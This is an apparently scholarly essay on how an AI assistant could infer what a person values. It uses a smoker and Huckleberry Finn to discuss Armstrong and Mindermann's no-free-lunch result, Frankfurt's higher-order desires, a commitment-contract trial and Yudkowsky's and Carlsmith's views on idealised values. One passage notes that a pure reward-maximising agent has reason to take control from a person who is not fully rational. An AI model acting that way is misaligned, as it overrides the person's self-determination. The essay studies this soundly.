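- She wants exactly what she does. Each action she takes has a reward of 1 and every alternative has 0, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Every cigarette is a success.
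- She wants the opposite of what she does. Each action she takes has a reward of −1 and every alternative has 0, but her planner picks the action with the lowest reward. Every cigarette is a failure, and so is everything else she does, including eating breakfast.

Her complaints about smoking don't rule out the second account, because her policy covers what she says as well as what she does. If she lights a cigarette and says she wishes she could stop, the second account assigns a reward of 1 to lighting it and another 1 to saying so. An observer who takes her words as evidence of her values, and not just as more behaviour to explain, is making a sensible assumption that did not come from the data.

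Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. So the smoker's behaviour alone rules out no hypothesis about what she wants. They call this a no-free-lunch result, computer scientists' name for a proof that no method of inference works without assumptions, and compare it to Hume's argument that one cannot derive an ought from an is.

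They also use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how much reward this ignorance could lose. An agent's regret is the difference between the reward it could have obtained and the reward it did obtain. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose quitting is worth 1 to the smoker and smoking −1, or the other way round. An assistant that picks one side risks a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin, its expected reward is 0 and the best possible reward is 1, so its expected regret is 1 in either case, and no other choice has a better worst case. The theorem covers only the worst case and doesn't show how likely that case is.

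### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that a theory in which the smoker wants the opposite of everything she does isn't needlessly complicated, even though it sounds that way.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function. Running the planner on the reward function in any compatible pair reproduces the smoker's policy, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. But the absurd accounts need little more than the policy. For the second, the program contains π, a line that gives a reward of 1 to the action π specifies, and a line that picks the action with the highest reward. All three absurd accounts are therefore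 about as simple as an explanation of her behaviour can be.

A separate argument starts from the sensible account, that she values her health and cigarettes tempt her. Negating both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour the same. The new account, that she values being ill and is bad at achieving it, is nearly as simple as the original. So we cannot rely on a preference for simplicity to distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

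These results depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the sensible account and every other account takes millions of characters. Measures of complexity in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their propositions to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing the sign of a reward function, add at most *c* to the length of a program. They rely on intuition for how small *c* should be. Its size matters because a simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length, so a difference of only ten bits makes one explanation about a thousand times as probable as another. Two accounts of "comparable complexity" can therefore have very unequal probabilities, although nothing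 in the argument suggests that the sensible account would be the more probable one.

In another step, Armstrong and Mindermann openly conjecture that the sensible account is substantially longer than the absurd ones. They need this to show that simplicity counts against the sensible account and doesn't merely fail to favour it. They argue that the sensible account has to contain a lot of detail about the size of each bias, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also cite evidence that judgements of rationality vary. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling puzzle and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. This evidence shows that observers disagree about which account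 is sensible, but not that every sensible account is long. If the smoker's brain really does contain something like a set of goals and a faulty planner, the shortest description of her behaviour might mention them. The argument from the reversed signs would still hold in that case.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the absurd accounts. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out the three simplest ones, but mixtures of them can still qualify, such as one in which the smoker is indifferent on weekdays and perfectly satisfied at weekends.

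### Habit, goal or change of mind

If behaviour is not enough, the observer could look at how the smoker produces it. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a poker player who has a strong hand and calls a bet, which ends the game. She may want to win money and have judged from the cards that her opponent's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She makes the same call in both cases, though the motives are opposite. If her decision procedure were a computer program with a variable named "estimate from cards", the observer could use it to tell the motives apart. But the observer would still have to trust that the variable means what its name suggests, and the parts of a human brain have no such labels.

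In The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, the psychologist Agnes Moors describes the traditional view that people smoke against their judgement out of habit. On this view, the sight of a cigarette triggers smoking directly, and a slower process that weighs outcomes fails to stop it. Moors thinks instead that the smoker usually has another goal, such as relieving stress or asserting independence, that outweighs concern for health. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the habit theory puts the cause of smoking in the planner and Moors puts much of it in the reward function.

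Researchers try to decide between these theories with a devaluation test. They make the outcome of a behaviour less attractive and see whether the behaviour declines. If it does, the person was pursuing that outcome, and if it doesn't, the researchers infer a habit. Moors reports that five recent attempts to demonstrate habit learning in humans failed. She also points out that the test can mislead, because someone who keeps eating under stress after she is full may be eating to reduce the stress. A behaviour that persists when one outcome is devalued may still be aimed at another, and the experimenter can never be sure of having tested them all.

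Neil Levy, in the same discussion, proposes that the addict often changes her mind. The brain's dopamine system normally responds to rewards that are better than expected and stops responding once it has learned to expect them. Addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the system never adjusts, and each cue that a drug is available continues to signal that things are better than predicted. The brain can resolve this discrepancy by revising its picture of the situation, so that she now judges this cigarette justified because the day has been especially trying. Levy calls the idea speculative and says the evidence does not settle it. If he is right, the smoker is sincere both when she says she wants to quit and when she lights up.

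These theories make different predictions, so evidence can make some of them less plausible. A smoker who takes up yoga and loses interest in cigarettes was probably smoking to relax. But that inference assumes she is competent enough to give up one way of relaxing when she finds a better one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people often agree when they judge each other's aims and lapses, so they must share premises they did not learn from observation, which the two call normative assumptions. They still see promise in an algorithm that starts by assuming the person is nearly rational and then adjusts its model of her planning to fit her mistakes.

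### Endorsement as a normative assumption

Most people would assume that the smoker's wish to quit has a special status. On this view, she values what she endorses when she reflects on her desires, and she makes a mistake when she acts against it.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its standard form in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A desire to smoke is a first-order desire, because its object is something to do. A desire to be free of that craving is a second-order desire, because its object is another desire. Frankfurt was especially interested in second-order volitions, in which a person wants a particular first-order desire to be her will, meaning the one that moves her to act. A person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. For example, a novelist might want to feel a craving for cigarettes in order to describe it, without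 wanting the craving to make her smoke. In a later lecture, Frankfurt (2005) traced this capacity to people's ability to observe their own minds as if from a distance and to approve or disapprove of what they find there.

Frankfurt's examples are drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to abstain. He wants the desire to abstain to win, but it loses. The willing addict is just as dependent, but he is happy for the craving to move him. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires wins. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the wanton can still both want the drug and want not to take it.

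The willing addict, the unwilling addict and the wanton could all take the same drug at the same times, so a record of their drug use would not distinguish them. Under the endorsement assumption, supplying the willing addict serves him, while supplying the unwilling addict serves a desire that he rejects. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) states the corresponding account of valuing, on which a person values the object of any desire that has this kind of higher-order approval. The assumption gives no answer for the wanton, because he has no higher-order attitude for an assistant to consult.

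Endorsing a desire differs from controlling it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explains that Frankfurt's willing addict acts freely but lacks free will, because the desire he acts on is only by coincidence one he wants to act on, and he would take the drug even if he came to hate it. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, observes that neither the willing nor the unwilling addict controls his actions, but that they differ in whether those actions express the self. An assistant that waited for evidence of self-control before helping someone would treat both addicts alike.

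### Whether higher-order desires have authority

Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why a desire should carry more weight because it is about another desire. The smoker's wish to be rid of her craving is one more thing she happens to want. She may have got that wish from a public health poster, just as she got the craving from her friends at school. If the assistant may doubt that her first-order desires represent her, it seems entitled to doubt that her second-order desires do.

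Appealing to higher-order desires does not obviously help. Suppose the smoker wants to lose her craving, but part of her also wants to remain someone who enjoys a cigarette with friends. These second-order desires conflict, and if endorsement settles conflicts, she needs a third-order desire about which should prevail. That desire may also have a rival, and so on without end. Frankfurt had answered in 1971 that a person can stop the series by committing herself decisively to one of her first-order desires, so that no further question arises. Watson replied that this merely refuses to continue the series, which he called "arbitrary."

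Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, follows Frankfurt's later attempts to do better. In an essay from the 1980s, Frankfurt compared making the decision to checking a sum. Someone can always check a sum again, but if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, it isn't arbitrary to stop. In the same way, the smoker can stop asking whether she really wants to quit once she finds no conflict or doubt and thinks more reflection is unlikely to expose any. This is a fair answer to the charge that any stopping point is arbitrary, but it explains less well why the decision has authority. Checking a sum helps find an answer that is correct whether or not anyone checks it. Frankfurt needs the decision itself to make the desire hers, so there is no correct answer for her to find before she decides.

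In 1992 he dropped the requirement of a decision and relied on satisfaction, which he defined as a state of the whole mind in which a person has no tendency or inclination to change her condition. No further desire has to approve of this state, so the regress ends. Peeters considers this condition too weak, and the smoker's case gives a reason to agree. Someone who has failed to quit eleven times may have no inclination left to try. She would then be as satisfied, in this sense, as a smoker who loves every cigarette, and an assistant that tested for satisfaction would conclude that both endorse smoking.

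Watson's own proposal was to look for authority outside desire. Following Plato, he distinguished what a person wants from what she values. Her values are the principles and ends that, when calm and honest with herself, she would say make up a good and defensible life. Such a judgement is about how to live rather than about her desires, so it starts no regress. It also fits how smokers talk, since they tend to say that smoking is bad for them, not that they have a desire about a desire. But the assistant would then rely on a judgement that can be wrong, as Huckleberry Finn's is when he decides he ought to turn in a runaway slave.

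Endorsing one desire may also lead a person to misdescribe the one she rejects. Frankfurt held that when a person identifies with one desire, its rival becomes external to her, even though she still feels it. Peeters reports that the philosopher David Velleman objected by comparing such a person to Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father but acknowledged only the love. On Freud's account, the man became ill because he had cut himself off from the hatred, so Velleman thought Frankfurt was recommending as a cure the very thing that had made the man ill. Frankfurt answered that repression hides a desire from consciousness, while a person who rejects a desire in his sense is fully aware of it. That answers the comparison with Freud, but an assistant can still make the mistake that worried Velleman. If Moors is right that the smoker uses cigarettes to get through unbearable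 days, an assistant that treats the craving as external to her will take away the cigarettes without making those days any easier to bear.

Siding with the higher-order desire also gives a worse answer in other cases with the same structure. *Wanting to Want*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a man named Larry whose upbringing taught him that homosexuality is wrong. He is attracted to his neighbour and desperately wants not to be. Like the unwilling addict, he has a desire he wants to be rid of, but few readers will want an assistant to help him suppress it. One contributor suggests that Larry's real higher-order desire is to do the right thing, and that he has a false belief about what that is. If he lost the belief, the conflict would disappear.

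This explanation is attractive, but it changes the assumption that the assistant serves what Larry endorses. The assistant would instead serve what he would endorse if he were better informed, and it would need a way to tell true beliefs about right and wrong from false ones. A writer on The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that people may side with reflection because, in the cases they usually meet, the urge someone rejects on reflection is to do something bad. If so, some of our confidence that the smoker "really" wants to quit comes from our own view of smoking. The writer calls this hypothesis speculative, but it gives the assistant a reason to check whether it would trust a higher-order desire whose content it disliked.

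### More than one way to settle

Kulveit and Hadshar doubt that appealing to meta-preferences, or preferences about preferences, removes a conflict. They think simple versions of this approach only move the conflict up a level, where the many stable combinations that Charlie Steiner accepts compete with one another.

The smoker's attitudes could settle into at least two stable combinations. In one, she has quit and is glad the craving has faded. In the other, she smokes, has stopped reproaching herself, and regards her old wish to quit as a fad. Nothing in either combination would push her out of it, and in both she would count as satisfied in Frankfurt's sense. Suppose that each month the stronger of her two attitudes, the craving or the wish to be rid of it, grows a little and weakens the other. A small difference at the start would then determine where she ends up, and an assistant that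 chooses which articles to show her could produce either result. Either way, it could truthfully report afterwards that she endorsed the way she lived.

Steiner accepts that there can be several good outcomes, and adds that a process that is supposed to find a unique one must have "its thumb on the scales" somewhere. That seems right about many of the smoker's choices. If she quits, she could be happy taking up running or choral singing, and the assistant has no reason to think that only one of these is right for her.

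His view is less help with the choice between quitting and contented smoking, because she doesn't now regard these as equally acceptable. By her present standards, she couldn't trust a process that ended her conflict by wearing down her wish to quit, even if it left her content. Steiner's requirement that people trust the process by their own standards therefore gives some authority to the attitudes she starts with, which is what Watson asked Frankfurt to justify. Another commenter, Micah Carroll, thinks aligning with meta-preferences could work for "most of the way" before it meets the same conceptual limits as aligning with preferences. That may be enough for a smoker whose reflective attitudes all support quitting.

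### Smokers who staked their own money

Even an assistant that was sure the smoker endorsed quitting would have to decide what to do about it. Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that an agent which only maximises a person's inferred reward has a reason to take control from her whenever she is not fully rational, because it could then get her more of what it thinks she wants. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet account for self-determination. A commitment device avoids this problem because the person using it restricts her own later choices.

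Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested such a device in a randomised trial on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Marketers from a local bank recruited 2,000 adult smokers on the street. The researchers randomly assigned 781 of them to be offered a special savings account, 603 to receive a card with a graphic picture of the harms of smoking, and 616 to a control group. Everyone got a pamphlet about the dangers of smoking and some tips on quitting.

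A smoker opened the account with at least 50 pesos, about one US dollar. For six months she could pay money in but not take any out, and the account earned no interest. She then took a urine test for traces of nicotine. If she passed, she got all her money back, and if she failed or didn't turn up, the bank gave it to charity. Most offers included weekly visits from a collector to pick up deposits.

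Of the 781 smokers who received the offer, 83 (11 per cent) accepted. Almost three-quarters of the 781 had said beforehand that they wanted to stop smoking at some point in their lives, and 18 per cent that they wanted to stop now. The published percentages imply that about one in eight of those who wanted to stop at some point accepted, and about one in six of those who wanted to stop now. People who accepted were more likely to expect to quit within six months. They were also more likely to say that they already avoided places that made them want to smoke, as Beth avoids the donut shop, though this difference was weaker once the researchers controlled for other characteristics.

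The average client had about 550 pesos at stake by the end, which the researchers roughly estimate at a fifth of a month's income. They also equate it with six months of spending on cigarettes, but in their table of the clients' initial answers that spending is about 99 pesos a week, which would make the stake worth less than six weeks of smoking.

At six months, 29 of the 83 clients passed the test. At twelve months the researchers tested people again, with little warning and no deposit at risk, and 21 of the 83 passed, including seven who had failed earlier. People who sign such a contract may be keener to quit than others, so the researchers estimated the effect of offering the account by comparing everyone who received the offer, including those who refused it, with the whole control group. The offer increased the proportion who passed at twelve months by 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points,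 from a base of roughly 9 to 15 per cent. The ranges reflect different assumptions about people who were not tested.

This is a large effect for a treatment that most people turned down, but the evidence for it is not very strong. The standard errors are about half the size of the estimates, so the effect is only just distinguishable from zero. At twelve months the researchers had test results for 1,161 of the 2,000 participants. The picture cards had no detectable effect, but the difference between the cards and the account was not statistically clear. Because a collector visited nearly all clients, Giné and colleagues cannot separate the effect of the threat of losing money from the effect of weekly contact with someone who would notice the smell of smoke. They also disclose that Karlan was president of a company offering commitment contracts online and that Zinman sat on its research advisory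 board.

Signing the contract is better evidence of endorsement than saying she would like to quit, because a smoker who was content with her habit would have little reason to risk her savings on giving it up. But in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, signing is just another action in her policy. The theory that she wants exactly what she does assigns her a reward of 1 for signing in March and another for smoking in April. The contract is evidence against that theory only if one assumes that people don't normally risk money to obstruct their own aims. That is a normative assumption too, although a modest one that even people who disagree about Frankfurt could accept.

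Even with that assumption, signing the contract doesn't show that a smoker has a second-order volition. She might sign because she prefers to be healthy next year, with no opinion about which of her desires should move her. She might also sign for unrelated reasons. About 12 of the 83 clients had not said they wanted to stop smoking at any time in their lives. One man told an interviewer he had joined at first to save for medicine for his wife, who had cancer. He did quit, and believed he would have quit eventually without the account.

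Refusal reveals even less, since most of the people who declined had said they wanted to quit one day. Some may not have trusted the bank, some may have been too poor to risk the money, and others, like a naive planner, may have been confident they could stop without help. An assistant that treated their refusal as proof that they were content to smoke would probably be wrong about many of them.

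Frankfurt thought that a person lacks free will if her will matches her second-order volitions by "only a happy chance". A smoker who signs a contract to forfeit her savings if she smokes, and then abstains, has brought about the match herself. But about two-thirds of the clients who signed failed, and they lost 277 pesos on average. They may have endorsed quitting as sincerely as those who succeeded, but most of them were still smoking.

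One woman passed the test, got her money back and stayed off cigarettes for about a year before she relapsed. She worked in a bar where customers and colleagues kept offering her cigarettes, and while the contract lasted, the fear of losing her savings had helped her refuse. Three years after she was offered the contract, she was smoking about twenty a day. She tentatively planned to quit within the next year but was not sure she would sign the contract again.

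## Huckleberry Finn and considered judgements that are wrong

In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck, a boy, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. As they approach the town where Jim hopes to turn towards the free states, Huck's conscience troubles him. He thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did Huck any harm. He concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, and sets off in a canoe to do it. He meets two armed men hunting for runaways, who ask whether the man on his raft is white or black. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't bring himself to do it, and says the man is white. When they decide to look for themselves, he lets them think there is smallpox on board, and they keep away.

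Afterwards Huck believes he has done wrong. An assistant that sided with his judgement would tell the men where Jim is. One that relied on Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires would probably do the same, since Huck is ashamed that he did not follow his conscience. Siding with the smoker's judgement seems natural because most people agree with her that she should quit.

Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974) uses the scene to examine conflicts between sympathy and a bad morality. On his reading, every argument Huck can think of favours turning Jim in, and only a feeling opposes them. Huck never comes to doubt that slavery is right. He decides that doing right is too much trouble and that in future he will do whatever comes handiest. Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, who praised SS leaders for carrying out mass murder in spite of their natural feelings. Both had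 a bad morality, but only Himmler let it override his sympathies. Bennett thinks it is sometimes right to overrule sympathy, as when a mother hands her screaming child to a doctor. He recommends checking one's principles against one's sympathies and being willing to revise the principles.

Huck fits the usual definition of akrasia. Heinzelmann (2020), in *Conflicting Judgments and Weakness of Will*, distinguishes akrasia from a dilemma, in which a person makes two overall judgements and cannot follow both, like a mother who must choose which of her two children to save. Huck makes only one overall judgement, and he is not simply paralysed when he fails to follow it. The words will not come, which might suggest that he is unable to follow it, but he improvises a smallpox scare with some skill to protect Jim.

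### Whether acting against one's judgement can be rational

Bennett credits Huck with a good feeling but no reasons. Nomy Arpaly gives him more credit in *On Acting Rationally Against One's Best Judgment* (2000) and *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). She argues that how rational an action is depends on how well it responds to the agent's reasons, which come from everything the agent believes and cares about. The agent's judgement about what it is best to do is only one of those beliefs. People reach that judgement by deliberating, and they can deliberate badly or leave out things they have noticed.

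Arpaly's example is Emily, who has always judged that she should take a doctorate in chemistry. During the programme she grows restless and sad. The research doesn't use her talents, and the students who enjoy it are very unlike her. She notices these things and they affect her mood, but she ignores them when she thinks about her career. One day she leaves, and considers herself irrational. Arpaly thinks Emily acts more rationally by leaving than by staying, because her feelings responded to good reasons that her judgement had missed. Arpaly accepts that acting against one's own judgement always involves some incoherence, but following a bad judgement can be worse.

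On this view, Huck has reasons too. He has spent a long time on the raft with Jim, has heard about his hopes and fears, and has come to see him as a person much like himself. Huck never reasons from this when he deliberates, but it stops him from betraying Jim when the men ask their question. Arpaly thinks he is responding to what makes betraying Jim wrong. Not every lapse with a good result meets this condition. A boy who kept quiet because he was afraid of men with guns would also have saved Jim, but he would not have been responding to anything he had perceived about Jim.

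The argument on the other side is that an agent governs itself by reaching conclusions and acting on them. If its conclusions don't determine what it does, it can't keep promises or carry out plans, and whether it acts well depends on which feeling is strongest. Huck's new policy of doing whatever comes handiest would probably serve Jim badly on a day when Huck was frightened or annoyed with him. Huck also couldn't adopt the better policy of acting against his judgement only when it is mistaken, because as soon as he believed a judgement was mistaken, he would no longer hold it.

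Arpaly answers that an account of rationality differs from a manual for rational agents. "Follow your best judgement" may be the best advice anyone can give Huck, even though he sometimes acts more rationally when he doesn't follow it. This seems right. The objection shows that akrasia is a poor policy, but not that Huck would have been more rational if he had told the men about Jim.

Unlike Huck, an assistant can believe that his judgement is mistaken while he still holds it, so it could adopt the policy that he can't. But it would need some way to recognise such mistakes, and Arpaly's argument doesn't supply one, beyond requiring that the contrary feeling respond to good reasons.

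### Acting for a part of oneself

In *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, Sebo suggests that people in these cases do act on a judgement about what is best, but what is best for only a part of themselves. He imagines someone who values her career slightly more when she is at work and her family slightly more when she is at home. When she explains her life in general, she describes a kind of average, a person who values both equally. Sebo calls this average her "center of psychological gravity". One morning she judges that leaving for work at nine is best for "me as a person", while leaving at ten is best for the part of her now in control. If she leaves at ten, she is akratic.

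Sebo thinks this can be rational. The average describes how she is over time, but the part in control describes how she is now, and she has to act now. The experience is confusing because she thinks of the average as the one who acts, so it seems to her that she has defied her own conclusion.

He also gives reasons why she should usually leave at nine. Her work self and her family self both want many things they can get only by cooperating. They are about equally good judges of most questions, so when they disagree, each has reason to doubt its own view. These reasons strengthen the case for self-government because they explain why a shared standpoint deserves authority without assuming that this standpoint is her true self.

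In Huck's case, Sebo's account distinguishes the part of him that has lived on the raft with Jim from the part that grew up among slaveholders. The first part is the better judge of what Jim is like, because only that part knows him well. Sebo allows one part to discount another that it rationally regards as less well placed to judge, so Huck's reluctance could be reasonable on this account too.

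Sebo's account doesn't fit Huck exactly, however, because it requires the part in control to make a best judgement of its own, and Huck is not aware of making any judgement in Jim's favour. Sebo can reply that people often don't notice which standpoint they are taking, but a judgement that goes unnoticed is hard to tell from an impulse. The account also gives an assistant little guidance about whom to serve. Averaging Huck's two outlooks would not reliably protect Jim, and an assistant that served whichever part was in control would have betrayed him if the men had arrived an hour earlier, while Huck's conscience was winning.

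### What Huck would want if he knew more

Idealisation defines Huck's values as what he would want if he were better informed, more reflective or more consistent, which avoids having to choose between his current judgement and his current reluctance.

Peter Railton's influential account in *Facts and Values* (1986) holds that a person's good is what an ideal adviser would want her to want. The adviser is the person herself, but with full and vivid knowledge of herself and her situation, and no errors of reasoning. Railton's *Moral Realism*, from the same year, describes a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

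Railton asks what the adviser would want for the actual person rather than for himself. A fully informed Huck wouldn't need to ask the way to the free states, but he would want the ignorant Huck to ask. Railton also intends this as an account of what is good for a person, and he explains moral rightness separately. Jim's freedom therefore counts only to the extent that the informed Huck cares about it. He probably would care, since he would know vividly what slavery does to Jim and where his own belief in slavery came from.

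In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applies a similar idea to what a superintelligent AI should do for humanity. He starts with Fred, who asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. He then extends the idea from facts to values. The AI would work out what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together.

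Another of Yudkowsky's examples reverses Huck's situation. Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky denies that killing Steve would help Fred. An assistant therefore could not help both Fred and Huck by always siding with feelings or by always siding with judgements. In a further version, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that can inspect his mind finds that he simply hates Steve, that he hopes to be free of hatred one day, and that without it he would be horrified by his plan. In both versions, extrapolation favours sparing Steve. It may likewise favour protecting Jim, if Huck's sympathy would survive greater knowledge and his belief in slavery would not.

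Yudkowsky argues that programmers shouldn't write their own moral principles into an AI, because later generations may regard some practice that is ordinary today the way people now regard slavery.

Yudkowsky sets a much stricter limit for human helpers. He measures the "distance" of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. The distance is short for the diamond, because Fred would agree at once, and medium for sparing Steve, because Fred would need a long education to see why he should. At a long distance, Fred would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks a person helping a friend should go no further than the friend would readily agree to, because people extrapolate badly and are too inclined to interfere in each other's lives "for their own good". Huck would not readily agree that Jim has a right to be free, so by this rule a friend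 who kept Jim hidden against Huck's protests couldn't claim to be carrying out Huck's wishes.

The friend could still refuse to help betray Jim. Yudkowsky points out that he need not help anyone in ways that conflict with his own ethics, and that whether killing Steve would help Fred is a separate question. An assistant could likewise refuse for Jim's sake, whatever Huck wanted. Refusing would be right, but it would not show that the assistant was aligned with Huck.

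Yudkowsky's proposal also requires wishes to cohere. The AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, without strong disagreement from others. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. Preventing something requires less agreement than bringing something about. Where extrapolated wishes are unpredictable or contradict themselves, the AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending, calls a programmer or shuts down safely.

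He presented all this as provisional and warned that he might abandon it within a year. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves the proposal for people who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with a complicated target. The AI would act only to the extent that most existing humans, once extrapolated, would predictably want the same things. The article's example of something nearly everyone might agree on is not being turned into paperclips.

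### Where reflection leads

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had more or less accepted idealisation as his best guess about what value is. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he explains why he came to doubt that it can give anyone an authoritative standard. The view he examines says that a person's idealised attitudes make something valuable for her, rather than merely helping her discover that it is. Readers tend to approve of an idealisation if it leads Huck to protect Jim, but they are then judging it by a moral truth they already accept. If the outcome of Huck's reflection is what makes something valuable for him, as this view holds, there is no independent answer by which to judge the idealisation.

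Carlsmith worries that the outcome of reflection may depend on the order in which a person learns things. He imagines a man who meets a woman who loves the Stoics, and who then reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. With a different girlfriend he might have ended up with different values, and more thorough reflection might depend on chance in the same way. Carlsmith also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. After reading it, people think they have seen something true, but beforehand they would call it brainwashing. Huck might read an escaped slave's memoir before or after a learned defence of slavery, and whichever he read first might affect how he took the other.

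The best reply is that an assistant needs agreement only on the decision it faces. Carlsmith points out that his possible idealised selves may disagree about a great deal without any of them wanting to spend their lives eating bricks. If nearly every reasonable course of reflection would lead Huck to protect Jim, it doesn't matter for that decision whether he would end up a Stoic or a Methodist. Similarly, under Yudkowsky's coherence condition, where people could develop in several directions, the AI would leave their options open and wait for them to decide.

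This reply works only if enough agreement remains. In *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, one contributor objects that coherence becomes harder the more we extrapolate, because people differ more in their ideals than in their everyday wishes. Another suggests finding the coherent wishes of humanity first and extrapolating them afterwards. Huck's town shows how that order could go wrong. If one counted only his white neighbours, their present wishes would largely cohere around slavery, and extrapolation would begin from there. The people they enslaved would strongly oppose it, so counting them too would prevent any such agreement. The result therefore depends on whom the procedure includes as well as on the order of its steps.

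Carlsmith also doubts that an idealised self would still be recognisable. No human brain could hold "full information", so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of tiny mirrored machines that exchange patterns of light. He can't explain why this world is good, except that it is a little like happiness and a little like abstract jazz, and it probably isn't conscious. He tells Carlsmith that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone badly wrong. Few people would ask a galaxy-sized descendant of their dog whether to have the dog put down, and Carlsmith wonders why the human case should be different.

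Yudkowsky's answer is to give an idealised self less influence the more distant it is from us, and to discount its recommendations faster than its warnings. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. This would be a poor reason to make people eat cheesecake today but a good reason not to let anyone destroy the existing supply. Yudkowsky distinguishes warnings from recommendations by how much of the future they exclude. Steering towards a narrow set of outcomes requires much more agreement than avoiding one. Galaxy Joe phrased his advice as a warning, but it excludes almost everything except his machines, so it would count as a recommendation.

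Huck's case doesn't require a being of this kind. Carlsmith says he trusts a more modest adviser, a ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and watch other people's lives closely but is not much cleverer than he is. A ghost of Huck could follow Jim's family for a year and come back with reasons that Huck would understand. Idealisation seems safest when the idealised self differs this little from the actual person, although Huck might still refuse to be persuaded.

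Choosing a procedure is harder to defend, because it already requires a value judgement. Carlsmith asks why a person should decide in a "cool hour" and not a hot one, or why her ideal self should have more empathy. Facts alone don't settle these questions. Huck sides with his conscience when he is alone with his thoughts, but with his sympathy when he is face to face with the men who would take Jim away. A procedure that requires calm, as Watson's account of valuing does, may therefore favour his conscience, while one that requires vivid acquaintance with Jim favours his sympathy. Someone who chooses the second because it frees Jim has assumed the answer that the procedure was supposed to provide.

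If Huck chose the procedure himself, he might choose badly, and nothing would then correct him. Later in the novel, when he again considers giving Jim up, he blames his wickedness on having skipped Sunday school, where he would have learned that people who do what he has done go to hell. Becoming better informed, as he understands it, would entrench his mistake.

An idealised Huck could make the choice instead, but someone must first decide how to idealise him. Requiring him to approve of the procedure afterwards doesn't help, because a successfully brainwashed Huck would also approve of his brainwashing. Adding checks doesn't settle the procedure either, because more could always be added. Carlsmith considers defining his own values as what ten copies of himself would conclude after a thousand years of carefully checked thought, and finds no reason not to ask for a hundred copies or a billion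 years.

Yudkowsky accepts that the process has to start somewhere. His procedure is only an "initial dynamic", which would ask people what procedure they want and then replace itself with that one. The programmers don't have to get it exactly right, as long as it works well enough to improve on itself. This is a good reply to the demand for a perfect starting point, but it helps less if different reasonable starting points lead to different final procedures, each acceptable by its own standards. Yudkowsky recognises this possibility and suggests that the AI could survey the starting points to see whether one stands out, but the AI would also need a standard for what stands out.

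Carlsmith responds by refusing to treat any idealised self as an authority. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self. People can consult the facts about what they would want under various conditions, as they might consult an adviser, but they still have to decide whom to listen to. These choices partly create their values. Carlsmith admits that he has not fully worked out how the choices can avoid being arbitrary.

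If he is right, an assistant cannot always compute its principal's values in advance, because some of them don't exist until the principal chooses. It can tell Huck about Jim's family and ask whether that changes anything. But the armed men want an answer now. If the assistant has to act before Huck has reflected, it must rely on a substantial moral premise of its own, such as that Huck's knowledge of Jim is a better guide than what he learned from slaveholders. The assistant's designers should defend that premise openly.

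### Preferences that stay incomplete

Reflection may also end without a complete ranking. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, supposes that the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much his mother would suffer. The choice would still be hard, because he has no way to weigh one value against the other. A minority of philosophers think that such choices are hard only because people don't know which option is better, so an ideal adviser could settle them. On Wang's view, even a fully informed adviser may judge that neither option is better and that the two are not equal.

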